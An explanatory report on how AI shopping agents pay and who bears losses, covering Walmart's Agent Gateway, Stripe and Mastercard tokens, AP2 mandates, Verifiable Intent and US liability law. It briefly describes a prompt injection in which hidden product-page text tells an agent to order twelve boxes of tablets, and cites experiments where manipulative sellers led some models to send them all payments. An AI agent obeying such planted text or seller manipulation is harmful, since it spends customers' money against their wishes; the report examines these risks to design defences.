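Walmart's design should be better for routine purchases, because an agent that stays within its limit can reorder detergent without asking, while Shopify's documentation requires the customer to confirm each order. Walmart can also build tools to fit its own delivery service, including one for choosing a time. Shopify's tools have to suit many kinds of shops, so they pass unusual requirements to the customer. Shopify has an extension that should reduce these handovers by letting a shop request extra details from the agent, such as the personal customs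 code that South Korea requires.

A retailer with its own gateway can still treat agents inconsistently. McSaveney cites a TechCrunch report that in early October Walmart's website was blocking Muse with a test to verify that visitors are human, even though Walmart was a Muse partner. A spokesperson said the blocks were unintentional. Merchants on Shopify can make the same mistake if they use their own bot defences, and McSaveney advises them to check for it.

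The biggest difference for merchants is that Walmart sets its own rules for agents and can change them if they hurt sales, while Shopify's decisions apply to all of its merchants at once. On September 21, the day Amazon began blocking Muse, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced a partnership to bring Muse's checkout to every Shopify store. The deal gave small shops access to a popular agent that they could hardly have negotiated on their own, but they had little say in whether to accept it.

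## How an agent pays without holding the customer's card

An agent that has filled the $62 basket still has to pay for it. If the customer gave the agent a card number, a thief who stole it from the agent could use it at almost any shop, and a dishonest seller who tricked the agent could charge far more than $62. The agent can instead use a payment token, which works for this purchase and little else. If the customer disputes the charge next month, the shop and the bank will also need evidence of what the customer agreed to, which a signed mandate provides.

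### A payment token from creation to charge

Stripe's version is the Shared Payment Token, which Stripe defines as a limited reference to a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account. Suppose a shop charges $62 for the basket, including tax and delivery, and the customer has approved it. The payment then goes as follows:

1. The customer gives the agent's app a card, or the app uses one it has on file, such as the card that pays for the customer's AI subscription.
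2. The app asks Stripe for a token. As Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* shows, the request includes the seller, the currency, a maximum amount and an expiry time. Here the maximum is $62, and the token might last an hour.
3. The app sends the token to the shop as part of the checkout, for example over UCP.
4. The shop can look up the card's brand and last four digits, along with the token's limits, but it never gets the full card number.
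5. The shop asks Stripe to charge the token. Stripe checks the limits and charges the card.

In a demonstration, Stripe issued a token for up to $25. A $25 charge went through, and a $50 charge failed. The seller had to change only one line of its software, to pass the token to Stripe in place of a card. Stripe also sends the seller fraud signals that it collects when it creates the token. These partly replace the signals that are lost when an agent does the shopping. The token can also represent other ways to pay. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in March that Affirm and Klarna, which let customers pay in instalments, were using it.

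Mastercard's system, Agent Pay, works similarly. The customer signs in to the agent's platform and authorises payment, and the platform obtains a single-use or limited-use token. The agent submits the token at checkout, and the shop's payment processor exchanges it for the card details and sends the payment through the ordinary card network. Mastercard says only agents that have registered and passed a security review can use the network.

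| Limit | Stripe's token | Mastercard's token |
|---|---|---|
| Which shop can charge it | Stripe enforces this | The processor, Mastercard or the card's bank could enforce this |
| How much | Stripe declines a larger charge | The same three could enforce this |
| How long it works | Stripe enforces this | The same three could enforce this |
| Which agents can pay | Companies need a Stripe account to issue tokens | Mastercard decides which agents to register |
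| Which products | The token has no product list | The token alone has no product list |

Mastercard's guide for merchants does not specify which company enforces the first three limits. The bank is well placed to do so, because it can see that a payment came from a certified agent and decline it.

These limits protect the customer from the shop much better than from the agent. The agent's side chooses the maximum when it requests the token. If the customer set a $50 limit but the agent mistakenly requests a $62 token and its app allows it, Stripe will honour the token. The token also doesn't stop the agent from spending the $62 on the wrong detergent.

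Whether a token works also depends on which network the shop uses. Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and American Express each have their own scheme, and AAIF notes that nobody has published an open standard that works across them. Stripe does offer a way to use its tokens outside its own network, and Muse's one-time-use card should work at a shop that doesn't support agent tokens.

### AP2's mandates

A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a customer allowed an agent to buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types, a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. FARIGATE, which sells software that checks mandates, points out that articles about the protocol's first version describe three types, named Intent, Cart and Payment.

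Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet arranged. A closed mandate covers one exact purchase.

| Mandate | What it records | Signer if the customer is present | Signer if the customer is absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable products, quantities and shops | Not needed | Customer | Shop |
| Closed checkout | The final basket | Customer | Agent | Shop |
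| Open payment | Limits on the amount, payee, payment method and dates | Not needed | Customer | Credential provider, card network and payment processor |
| Closed payment | The exact amount, payee and payment method | Customer | Agent | Credential provider, card network and payment processor |

The credential provider is the service, such as a digital wallet, that supplies the means of payment. The card network takes part in only some payments.

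When the customer is present, the shop first signs the final basket, so it cannot later claim it offered a different price. The agent prepares the two closed mandates and passes them to a screen that AP2 calls the trusted surface. Like UCP's confirmation screen, this surface must run without an AI model. The customer approves with a fingerprint or similar check, and the screen signs both mandates. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with its own basket and takes payment.

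When the customer is present, a mandate adds little to an ordinary checkout, where the customer also sees the basket and presses a button. AP2 acknowledges that a traditional checkout can often replace the customer-present version. Mandates matter more when the customer is absent, for example asleep or at work.

In that case the customer signs open mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key, so another program that steals them cannot use them. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents both sets. The shop and the credential provider can then check that the purchase falls within the customer's limits.

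If the customer approves one 100-ounce bottle of detergent by its product number, the refill pouch fails the check, and so do the twelve boxes of tablets from the earlier example of hidden text in a product description. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent such tricks, and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. A looser mandate gives less protection, because if the customer allows any of twenty detergents, a tricked agent can still pick the worst of them.

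"Signed by the customer" can also mean two things in AP2. The customer may sign with the key to a digital credential issued by a bank or other issuer, or the agent's maker may sign on the customer's behalf after the customer approves. The second method is easier to set up, but the mandate is then only as reliable as the maker. A fault in the maker's approval screen could produce a valid signature for a purchase the customer never saw.

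### A $62 charge against a $50 mandate

Suppose the customer signs an open payment mandate for $50 before leaving for work. Shortened, and with descriptions in place of some details, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 5000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees", "allowed": ["(the shop)"] },
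    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "(fingerprint of the open checkout mandate)" }
  ],
  "cnf": "(the agent's public key)",
  "exp": "(expiry time)"
}
```

The agent fills the basket and signs a closed payment mandate for `6200`, or $62. It sends both to the credential provider, which compares 6200 with the limit of 5000, or $50, and refuses to issue a token. The agent receives a signed receipt with an error code and cannot pay. As with Walmart's own check, a forgetful or tricked agent cannot exceed the limit, because the credential provider makes the comparison in ordinary software.

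Two of AP2's error codes could apply. `invalid_mandate` means the mandate does not allow the purchase, and it ends the attempt. `unresolved_constraint` means the checker could not confirm that the purchase meets the limits, and it can prompt the agent to bring the customer back. `invalid_mandate` fits a plain overspend better. Either way, the customer can still approve the $62 directly by signing new closed mandates.

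The check uses the final amount, including tax and delivery. If the agent removes the tablets to bring the goods down to $47 and the shop adds $5 for delivery, the $52 charge also fails. The shop doesn't need to see the payment mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the money. This helps the customer, because a shop that knew about the $50 limit might steer the agent towards a $49.99 basket.

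AP2 also separates two kinds of limit that Walmart's announcement leaves unclear. An amount range applies to each payment, while a budget applies to the total. An open mandate normally covers one purchase, but the customer can allow the agent to reuse it, for example weekly or whenever necessary. If a reusable mandate has an amount range of up to $50, two $31 orders both pass. If it also has a $50 budget, the second order fails because the total would reach $62. The credential provider is the natural choice to keep the running total because it sees every payment it funds.

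The rules against using one mandate twice are weaker. The agent must not present a mandate again while an earlier attempt is still open, but a faulty or hijacked agent might do it anyway. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject the duplicate, but AP2 does not require them to.

AP2 is also inconsistent about currency units. It defines the amount range in cents, but one of its examples writes the maximum as `100.50`, and the budget example uses dollars. A developer who copies the wrong example could turn a $50 limit into 50 cents or $5,000.

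Signatures help only if software checks them. AAIF cites research from July 2026 that found 33 protocol vulnerabilities across three agent-commerce platforms. Attacks using these vulnerabilities exploited weak checks in the payment flow and worked regardless of which AI model ran the agent.

A shop also has to support mandates before an agent can use them there. UCP turns on AP2 for a checkout only when both the shop and the agent's platform list it as a capability. Otherwise the agent has to get the customer's confirmation, as described earlier.

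### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed another signed record, Verifiable Intent, and published it on March 5, 2026. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, describes it as a record that links the customer's identity, the customer's instructions and the resulting purchase. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, divides the record into three layers:

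| Layer | Signer | Content | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's credential provider | The customer's email, the card's last four digits and the public key of the customer's device | About a year |
| 2 | The customer's device | The final purchase, or limits for the agent | About 15 minutes for a final purchase; 1 to 30 days for limits |
| 3, only if the customer is absent | The agent | The payment details for the card network, and the basket for the shop | About 5 minutes |

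A $50 limit for the agent's weekly shopping would therefore need a new signature at least once a month, whereas the access a customer grants through PAP lasts until someone revokes it. Monthly renewal is a nuisance, but it stops a forgotten permission from lasting for years.

In layer 3, the shop and the network each get only the information they need: the shop gets the contents of the basket, and the network gets the amount to charge. The two halves of layer 3 contain a matching fingerprint, so an investigator can later match them to show that the payment was for that basket.

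Software can check the amount, the payee and the merchant, but descriptions such as brand, colour and size only provide context. If the customer asked for "a bottle of detergent" without approving a particular product, an agent that buys a refill pouch could pass every check.

In both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, the customer signs a set of limits and the agent then signs the purchase. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, explains that AP2 defines how consent is created and shared, while Verifiable Intent defines how to prove it. The division isn't strict, because AP2's mandates are already signed evidence. The two designs differ more clearly in who vouches for the customer. Verifiable Intent always starts with a credential provider that knows the customer's card, whereas AP2 also accepts a signature from the agent's maker. Verifiable Intent can also work with protocols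 other than AP2.

The two may grow closer, since Google and Mastercard have contributed them to the FIDO Alliance's work on standards for agent payments. FIDO Alliance (2026) announced this on April 28, just before the May to October period, although the UCP blog listed AP2's move among June's announcements.

### A limit at the shop or a limit on the payment

A customer can set a $50 limit on the payment itself or in a shop's account system, as Walmart plans to offer through its Agent Profiles. The two limits differ once the agent uses a second shop, for example if it spends $31 at Walmart and $31 at a Shopify shop in the same week, for a total of $62.

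| | Limit in a Walmart account | Payment tokens | AP2 mandate with a $50 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Walmart and Sam's Club | One seller for each Stripe token | Every shop the mandate allows |
| Who enforces it | Walmart | Stripe, or companies on the card network | The credential provider |
| Result of the two $31 orders | Both go through, because Walmart does not count the other shop's order | Both go through, each with its own $31 token | The second fails |
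| What the shop has to do | Build its own account controls | Accept the token | Support AP2 |

Only the AP2 budget limits the household's total spending here. Stripe's tokens all come from one company, but each covers only one seller, so somebody has to add up the amounts. The agent's wallet could do this before it requests each token.

AP2's rule for approved products does not let an agent split one shopping list across several checkouts. A customer could set a $50 budget for two shops or approve an exact list at one shop. The customer would need separate mandates to approve exact lists at both, such as detergent from one and paper towels from the other.

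For purchases at Walmart, Walmart's limit needs no support from the agent's maker, the customer's bank or a wallet. It is also easier to cancel than an AP2 mandate, because the customer can cancel it in their Walmart account. AP2 recommends that the agent's own app let customers manage their active mandates, but that app may be the source of the problem. AP2 also recommends short expiry times, which reduce the damage.

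A shop can use both kinds of limit. AP2 lets a merchant act as a credential provider, so a retailer that stores its customers' cards could check their mandates itself. EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol* reports that OnePay, Walmart's financial-services arm, adopted AP2 as a credential provider and will help Google's agents apply customers' spending limits and merchant restrictions. There is no sign yet that the Agent Gateway uses OnePay this way. If it did, a customer might be able to set one limit covering both Walmart and other shops.

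### Payments between machines

An agent may also need to buy things for its own use. While comparing detergents, for example, it might pay a few cents for a database of past prices. Such purchases are too small and too quick for a normal checkout.

x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol both handle them with an old feature of the web. When a server cannot return a page, it sends a numbered status, such as 404 for a missing page. Status 402 means "Payment Required", and websites hardly used it until Coinbase built x402 around it. Stripe demonstrated the Machine Payments Protocol, which it developed with the blockchain company Tempo, by buying weather data:

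1. The agent asked a server for the weather at a New York ZIP code.
2. The server replied with status 402, a price of one cent in a stablecoin, and an address for the payment.
3. The agent paid and sent the request again with proof of payment.
4. The server checked the proof and returned the data.

The demonstration used a test network, so no real money moved. Without such a protocol, a person would first have to open an account with the weather company and get an API key, perhaps to make a single request.

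The exchange is short because weather data needs no delivery address and arrives in the same reply as the receipt. The $62 basket needs a delivery window and a tax calculation, and may also need a substitute for the paper towels and a refund for the tablets. A shop would have to add all of these to the 402 exchange, whereas UCP already has most of them. Stripe likewise uses UCP for ordinary shops and machine payments for companies that sell to software.

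The other reason is cost. Roberts notes that merchants and payment networks have avoided small charges, such as 27 cents or $1.87, partly because of the cost of processing them. Stablecoins can make such charges practical. A grocery order is large enough to justify the cost of processing a card payment, and the customer may want the card's protections.

The two protocols differ in which payment methods they accept. The Machine Payments Protocol accepts cards, wallets, stablecoins and Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens, and has payment sessions for continuing use. AAIF describes x402 as a stablecoin system, but Lambert of Mastercard told Roberts that it can also carry card payments if both sides agree. Neither protocol suits every digital seller yet. At Stripe's event, Guillaume Poncin of Alchemy said that most of these protocols don't support his company's pricing well, because $1 buys thousands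 of requests.

Pay for Machines, which Mastercard presented in the week before October 26, uses x402. In Mastercard's example, the owner of a small snack business gives an agent $400 to run an advertising campaign. The agent buys images, music and a script from different sellers and pays for the adverts. A limit on the payment side suits this case, because no single seller could enforce the $400 total.

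### Which systems are live

| System | What the records show | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Alipay's AI Pay | 120 million transactions, according to Forrester | February 13, 2026 |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | "Hundreds" of transactions in pilots, also from Forrester | December 18, 2025 |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Available for purchases from retailers and some government services, according to Roberts | October 26, 2026 |
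| Stripe's Shared Payment Token | Chosen for payments in Microsoft's Copilot Checkout, according to Forrester | January 8, 2026 |
| AP2 | Early pilots, with no verified production use by outside companies, according to the software vendor Lumar | July 28, 2026 |
| Verifiable Intent | Draft 0.1, with integration into Agent Pay planned | March to April 2026 |
| Machine Payments Protocol | Open to requests for early access | March 18, 2026 |

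Alipay's figure is far larger than Visa's, but they measure different things. Most of Alipay's transactions came from people buying food and drink inside Qwen, Alibaba's AI app, and many of those customers were probably present to approve the order. Alibaba's group also supplied the assistant, the shopping service and the payment system, so it did not need to persuade outside shops to adopt anything. Visa's pilots had to connect separate companies, and Visa's figure dates from December 2025.

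Mastercard's early tests were also small. In March, Mastercard and the bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent, but Mastercard said it was not yet a commercial launch. By October, Mastercard was presenting Agent Pay as a way for Muse and similar agents to pay retailers and settle parking tickets.

Visa brought its payment network into ChatGPT in June, the UCP blog reported. Visa's certified agents pay with tokens, so the ChatGPT link presumably also keeps card numbers away from the model. The link gives Visa a much larger potential audience, since Forrester put ChatGPT at 900 million weekly users in February. No known figure shows how many of those users have bought anything through it, and Forrester found that few had used Instant Checkout, the earlier attempt to sell inside ChatGPT.

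## Who bears the cost when an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose the payment goes through and the shop delivers a refill pouch instead of the bottle the customer wanted. Most shops would take it back. If the shop refuses, or the customer notices too late, the cost falls on the customer, the shop, the card issuer or the agent's maker, depending largely on how the mistake happened.

### Four kinds of mistake

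An agent can misread the request, for example by taking "the usual detergent" to mean the cheapest size of the usual brand. The shop's data can be wrong, so that a customer who orders a bottle receives a pouch. A hostile page can mislead the agent, as in the earlier example of hidden text containing an instruction to order twelve boxes of tablets. Someone can also use the agent without permission, for example by taking over the customer's account with the agent's maker.

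| Mistake | $50 spending limit | Approval of each purchase | Signed mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the request | Does not stop a wrong item that costs less than $50 | Stops it if the customer notices the word "pouch" | Stops it if the mandate names the exact product, but not if it allows any detergent |
| The shop's data are wrong | Stops only a charge above $50 | Rarely helps, because the customer sees the same wrong listing | Does not stop it, but proves what the shop offered if the shop signed the basket |
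| A hostile page misleads the agent | Stops twelve boxes for $180, but not one overpriced box for $45 | Stops both if the customer sees the real order and reads it | Stops both if it fixes the product, quantity and price |
| Someone uses the agent without permission | Caps the loss, unless the thief can raise the limit | Stops it only if the request reaches the real customer | Stops purchases outside existing mandates, unless the thief can get new ones signed |

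Approval is as strong as this table suggests only if the customer reads every request. The spending limit works even when nobody is paying attention, but it reduces only the size of mistakes, not how often they happen.

### Experiments on what agents choose

Controlled experiments show that agents can choose badly without breaking any instruction. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where AI models from several companies bought products. They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating and labels to measure how much each affected the choice. Position on the page had a strong effect, though the favoured position differed between models. The agents avoided products labelled as sponsored and preferred those the platform endorsed. A seller could also gain market share by rewording its product description to suit a particular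 search.

Newer models in that study did better when one product was clearly best, but they still had position biases. Such a bias might lead a customer to pay $2 more for a similar detergent. That doesn't count as an error under any refund rule, and the customer may never find out.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, simulated a market in which some agents bought for consumers and others sold for businesses. All the models tended to take the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. When the researchers had sellers try to manipulate the buyers, some models resisted and others sent all their payments to the manipulative sellers.

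These results come from 2025 models in artificial markets, so they are a poor guide to how often agents make mistakes now. The 2026 tests described earlier, such as ClawBench and Shopify's own checkout test, mostly measure whether an agent can finish a task, and an agent can complete a checkout with the wrong product. There is no known figure for how often the agents of late 2026 buy the wrong thing in real shops.

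### Returns and responsibility at Walmart

Walmart handles most mistakes through its ordinary returns process, which customers can use if an agent does not act as intended, EconoTimes reports. The customer does not have to show whether the agent misread the request or a page misled it. For an unopened pouch, this is probably all the protection most people need. Walmart pays to handle the return, and the customer spends some time on it.

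American law gives customers no general right to return goods that aren't defective just because they bought them online, so returns depend on the shop's policy. That policy usually doesn't cover goods the customer has opened, returns made after the deadline, or certain kinds of product.

The customer is responsible for the order itself. The fullest account of Walmart's terms is Makhana Mornings' *What exactly can your AI shopping assistant buy?* (2026), published on a small Indian business site. Under those terms, anything an authorised agent does within the scope the customer granted counts as the customer's own action. The customer must monitor the agent and promptly report any sign that it has exceeded that scope.

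Walmart holds agents to a stricter standard. *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026) quotes a report in The Verge that agents "must not take actions beyond what the shopper intends". An agent that buys the pouch under a $50 limit has stayed within its scope but broken Walmart's rule, because it went against the customer's intention. The purchase still counts as the customer's. Walmart can block the agent, but that does not refund the customer.

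Walmart compares a profile to an extra cardholder on a credit card, which also suggests that the customer would pay for an agent's mistakes. The main cardholder normally owes the bank for whatever the extra cardholder buys, including things the main cardholder would never have chosen.

Returns are harder when another company sells the goods through Walmart's marketplace. ConductAtlas quotes Walmart's Terms of Use of September 9, 2026, under which such products "can only be returned to that Marketplace Retailer in accordance with its return policy." Walmart's stores do accept eligible marketplace returns on the seller's behalf, though, according to Walmart's rules for sellers. Some goods are exempt from this standard process, typically luxury items, freight and orders that ship in several boxes. For those, the customer has to contact the seller, who must provide a return label. An agent that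 saves $3 by choosing a marketplace seller may leave the customer with a worse returns policy, and the customer would not learn this if asked to approve only the price.

Futurism's *Damaged Goods* reports that Target's terms also count an agent's purchases as authorised by the customer. Target "does not purport to guarantee" that an agent will act exactly as the customer intends, and tells customers to review their orders regularly. A spokesperson linked the new wording to a forthcoming shopping assistant based on Google's Gemini. TechSpot notes that purchases made through Gemini remain eligible for return under Target's standard policy, so Futurism seems too harsh in taking the wording as proof that Target does not stand by its product. But a customer who discovers an unwanted order after the return deadline has little recourse.

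Shops bear costs too, even when they fill the order correctly. They have to process the return and may not be able to resell the goods. PYMNTS found that 80% of merchants expect to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents. Unless the contract provides for a refund of that charge, a shop could lose money on the sale.

### American Express's protection for agent errors

American Express has gone further than the retailers. On April 14, 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, it announced protection for customers whose registered AI agents make erroneous purchases. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set these conditions:

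- The customer uses an eligible American Express credit card issued in the United States.
- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- The agent has sent American Express a record of what the customer wanted to buy, which the customer has authenticated.
- The purchase differs from that record.
- The customer has first tried to return the goods, where a return is possible.

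If the record specifies one 100-ounce bottle and the agent buys a pouch, the purchase differs from the record. Once the customer has started a return, the protection can cover the full charge and other reasonable costs that the error directly caused, presumably including return postage.

Whether a purchase counts as an agent error depends on the result, so a purchase caused by hidden text on a page should also count if it departs from the record. If the shop packs a pouch by mistake, that should not count as an agent error, since the agent bought what the customer asked for. The customer would use the ordinary dispute process instead.

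American Express may reject a claim when the request was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. This excludes many of the requests where people most want an agent's judgement. If a customer asks for the best detergent under $20 and gets a bad one, nobody can easily prove an error.

The protection may also not be available yet. Mastercard's guide for merchants describes it as launched, but American Express's own announcement is in the future tense. In April the company had not finished the specification for registering agents, and without registered agents no purchase could qualify. Fortune noted that few people were buying things through agents at the time, so the promise would have cost American Express little at first. The published terms also don't specify whether American Express will bear the losses or recover them from shops or agents' makers.

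### When a card charge counts as unauthorised

Under US federal law, a credit-card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use (unrelated to the $50 spending limit in the running example). Use is unauthorised when the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from the use. Someone has apparent authority when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that person has permission.

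A thief who breaks into the customer's account at the company that makes the agent has no authority, so the cap should apply. It is less clear whether the cap applies when a teenager uses a parent's agent, because the parent may have allowed this before.

When an agent buys the wrong detergent, the customer has still linked the agent to the account, given it a way to pay and told it to buy detergent. The customer never wanted a pouch, but the agent had authority to shop, so a bank could reasonably treat the charge as authorised. The $50 cap on liability for unauthorised charges would then give no protection.

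A purchase is harder to classify when the agent exceeds its authority, for example by spending $62 when the customer allowed $50. For credit cards, the answer depends on state law about when one party can bind another. Debit card rules are harsher on the customer. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from bank accounts, a customer who gives someone a card is liable for everything that person spends, even beyond the agreed amount, until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The commentary was written with family members and co-workers in mind. Software is not a legal person, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply the rule to an agent or to the company that runs it.

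Customers can also dispute a credit-card charge as a billing error, for example when the shop did not deliver the goods as agreed. They generally have 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing the charge. A dispute works well if the listing promised a bottle and a pouch arrived, but it probably fails if the agent ordered a pouch by mistake, because the shop delivered what the agent had agreed to buy.

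### Contracts that software makes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model law that 49 US states have adopted; New York has its own statute. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action, which fits a shopping agent well. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about the deal or read its terms. A customer therefore cannot avoid the contract just because they never saw the basket.

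Section 14 does not settle whose contract it is. Under section 9, an electronic action binds a person if it was that person's act. A shop can prove this in any manner, including by showing that its security procedure worked. Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract made by an electronic agent is valid if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The 1999 Act's drafters generally regarded a program as a tool whose user is responsible for what it does. They also foresaw programs that might act autonomously and left room for courts to adapt.

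The case for holding the customer responsible is that the customer chose the agent and could have set tighter limits, while the shop had no way to know that the order was a mistake. The case against is that a modern agent chooses among products in ways its user cannot predict, and that the maker, unlike the customer, can test and correct it. A customer might be able to sue the maker, but hardly anyone would do so over a $15 pouch.

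Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the effect of the error if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly, return the goods or follow the other party's reasonable instructions, and not have benefited from the goods. This rule suits someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website.

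The section fits agent shopping badly because the customer's own software made the error. A court might treat the agent's slip as the customer's, or hold that the section does not apply and turn to the general law of mistake. Even if the court treats the slip as the customer's, a shop that shows the final order and waits for confirmation has given a chance to correct it. The confirmation screen that UCP requires may therefore protect the shop legally as well as help the customer.

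The table applies these rules to the four kinds of mistake. It assumes an American customer who pays by credit card.

| Mistake | What the customer can try | Who probably pays if a return is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the request | American Express's protection, if it is available and applies | The customer |
| The shop's data are wrong | A billing dispute | The shop |
| A hostile page misleads the agent | A claim that the seller committed fraud | The seller if the customer can prove the trick and find the seller; otherwise perhaps the customer |
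| Someone uses the agent without permission | A report of unauthorised use | The card issuer or the shop, apart from up to $50 |

The agent's app can also introduce an inaccurate description. Forrester's *Agentic Commerce’s Success Centers On Overcoming Key Frontiers In Consumer Trust* raises the question of who is liable for a return when inaccurately generated product content leads an agent to place the wrong order. If the shop's page correctly describes a pouch but the app's summary calls it a bottle, the shop has a good defence. The customer then has a complaint against the app's maker, but no card-dispute category is designed for it.

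### Whether better records settle disputes

Payment companies expect signed records to make these disputes easier to resolve. Mastercard tells merchants that they will be able to compare an agent's purchase with what the customer authorised, spot agents that have been tricked, and score an order's risk by how well it matches the customer's instructions. It also promises that "any disputes can be resolved fairly". Mastercard describes this exchange of instructions between agents and merchants as "future facing", so merchants cannot yet count on it.

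Signed records can help settle some disputes. If a customer denies placing an order, a signature from the customer's own device is strong evidence that they approved it. If the agent spent $62 under a $50 mandate, anyone can compare the two amounts and see that it overspent. A basket that the shop signed shows whether the shop offered a bottle or a pouch, but not which one was in the parcel.

Sellers have good reason to want such records. PayPal's Seller Protection, for example, covers only payments marked eligible at the time of sale, and a seller who responds late to a claim can lose a case that would otherwise have qualified. A signed approval would give the seller evidence to send immediately.

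A mandate is much less useful when the complaint is that the agent chose badly. Suppose the customer allows any detergent up to $20. The agent buys a poorly reviewed one for $19.50, although the customer's usual brand was on sale for $12. Every signature is valid, and the purchase is within the limit. The record proves that the customer permitted the purchase, which weakens their claim against the shop. To judge the choice, someone would need to know which other products the agent saw, at what prices, and why it rejected them. The agent's maker may have that information, but it has an interest in the outcome.

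The record can also contain the original mistake. A customer may say "the big one I always get", which the agent writes down as "detergent, at least 90 ounces". If the customer signs that wording without noticing the problem, a 96-ounce pouch fully satisfies the mandate, and the signature becomes evidence that the customer wanted what the agent wrote.

More precise instructions reduce this problem. Makhana Mornings gives the example of a small seller who asks an agent to "buy 100 envelopes for no more than ₹800 including delivery, once". If the agent buys 200 envelopes or signs up for monthly deliveries, it has clearly made an error. A vague instruction such as "keep packaging stocked" gives an investigator almost nothing to check the purchase against. But a customer who specifies the product, quantity, price and delivery terms has already done much of the work of shopping.

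## Why Walmart chose MCP, and how the protocols compete or combine

Walmart built its gateway on MCP without rejecting the other protocols. It had helped Google develop UCP earlier in the year, and it announced the gateway 15 days after joining Meta and Sierra in announcing PAP. MCP also does a different job from those two, carrying an agent's requests to a shop while UCP defines the checkout and PAP handles the sign-in.

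### Walmart's other alliances

| Protocol | Walmart's part in it | Since |
|---|---|---|
| ACP | Sold goods in ChatGPT through Instant Checkout, until March 2026 | Autumn 2025 |
| UCP | Helped develop it, and sells through Google's Gemini | January 11, 2026 |
| PAP | One of the eight original developers | October 6, 2026 |
| MCP | Built the Agent Gateway on it | October 21, 2026 |

Walmart's financial-services arm, OnePay, has also adopted AP2.

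PYMNTS's *Walmart Teams With Google to Promote ‘Agent-Led Commerce’* describes the January deal as a partnership built around UCP. Rijo reports that Walmart and Target turned on checkout inside Gemini and Google's AI search the day UCP launched. Customers can combine items they pick in the chat with their existing Walmart or Sam's Club basket. According to RetailWire's *Walmart Plans to Overhaul 650 Stores*, UCP also lets a retailer put its own offers and loyalty messages into the conversation and keep control of the customer relationship.

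Walmart helped Google develop UCP but has less say over it than the other four companies that did so: Shopify, Etsy, Target and Wayfair. All four had seats on the council that governs the protocol when it grew to ten members in April, and Walmart had none. The council has room for 16, so Walmart may still join.

The groups behind the protocols also overlap. Bret Taylor, who leads Sierra and its work on PAP, chairs OpenAI, which co-created ACP. BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents* reported on October 6 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had joined PAP, but OpenAI became a design partner three days later. Taylor said PAP would let companies tell bots from people and see what agents do on their sites. Walmart wants much the same benefit from its gateway.

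Walmart has good reason to work with all of these groups. Someone who shops through Gemini will not switch to ChatGPT just because Walmart prefers ACP, so Walmart may lose orders if it leaves out any assistant.

### Whether the gateway uses UCP or PAP

Walmart has not disclosed whether the gateway uses UCP or PAP. Press reports, such as Sunil's, mention only MCP. The gateway could still use either protocol, because UCP can run over MCP and a PAP file can direct agents to an MCP server.

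Walmart plans to let an agent place a $40 order without confirmation if the customer has set a $50 limit, but UCP normally requires the customer to confirm each order. To offer this feature through UCP, Walmart would have to add AP2 mandates, which OnePay's support for AP2 makes possible. Walmart may instead have written its own checkout tools.

The evidence for PAP is weaker. A customer links an agent by signing in on Walmart's own page, as PAP requires, but many services that use OAuth work the same way. Walmart's list of approved agents would also be compatible with PAP, since PAP lets each company decide which agents to admit.

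Outsiders could look for a UCP profile or a `poppy.json` file on Walmart's website, but neither would settle the question. Walmart probably needs a UCP profile to sell through Gemini, whatever protocol the gateway uses. A `poppy.json` file would be more informative if it listed the gateway's address.

### Walmart's reasons, stated and inferred

Walmart's published reasons explain why it wants a gateway, but not why it chose MCP. Besides the slow website and muddled purchase records described earlier, Walmart cites customer choice. Its chief executive, John Furner, says customers decide how they shop. If they choose an agent, he wants Walmart to be there and the customer to stay in control, as 虎嗅网 reports. Walmart said in its announcement, quoted by Rijo, that shopping with an agent "won't be for everyone, and it doesn't have to be".

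Walmart's reasons for choosing MCP itself therefore have to be inferred. The most likely reason is that many agents already support it. A company whose agent already uses MCP to access calendars and databases can connect it to Walmart without adding support for a new message format, although the agent still has to work with Walmart's particular tools.

Walmart's engineers also know MCP already. Walmart's *From models to agents* describes WIBEY, an internal system for building and using AI agents. WIBEY uses MCP to find and reach those agents, and A2A to pass tasks between them. A public gateway needs much stronger defences than an internal tool, but experience with WIBEY must have made MCP an easier choice.

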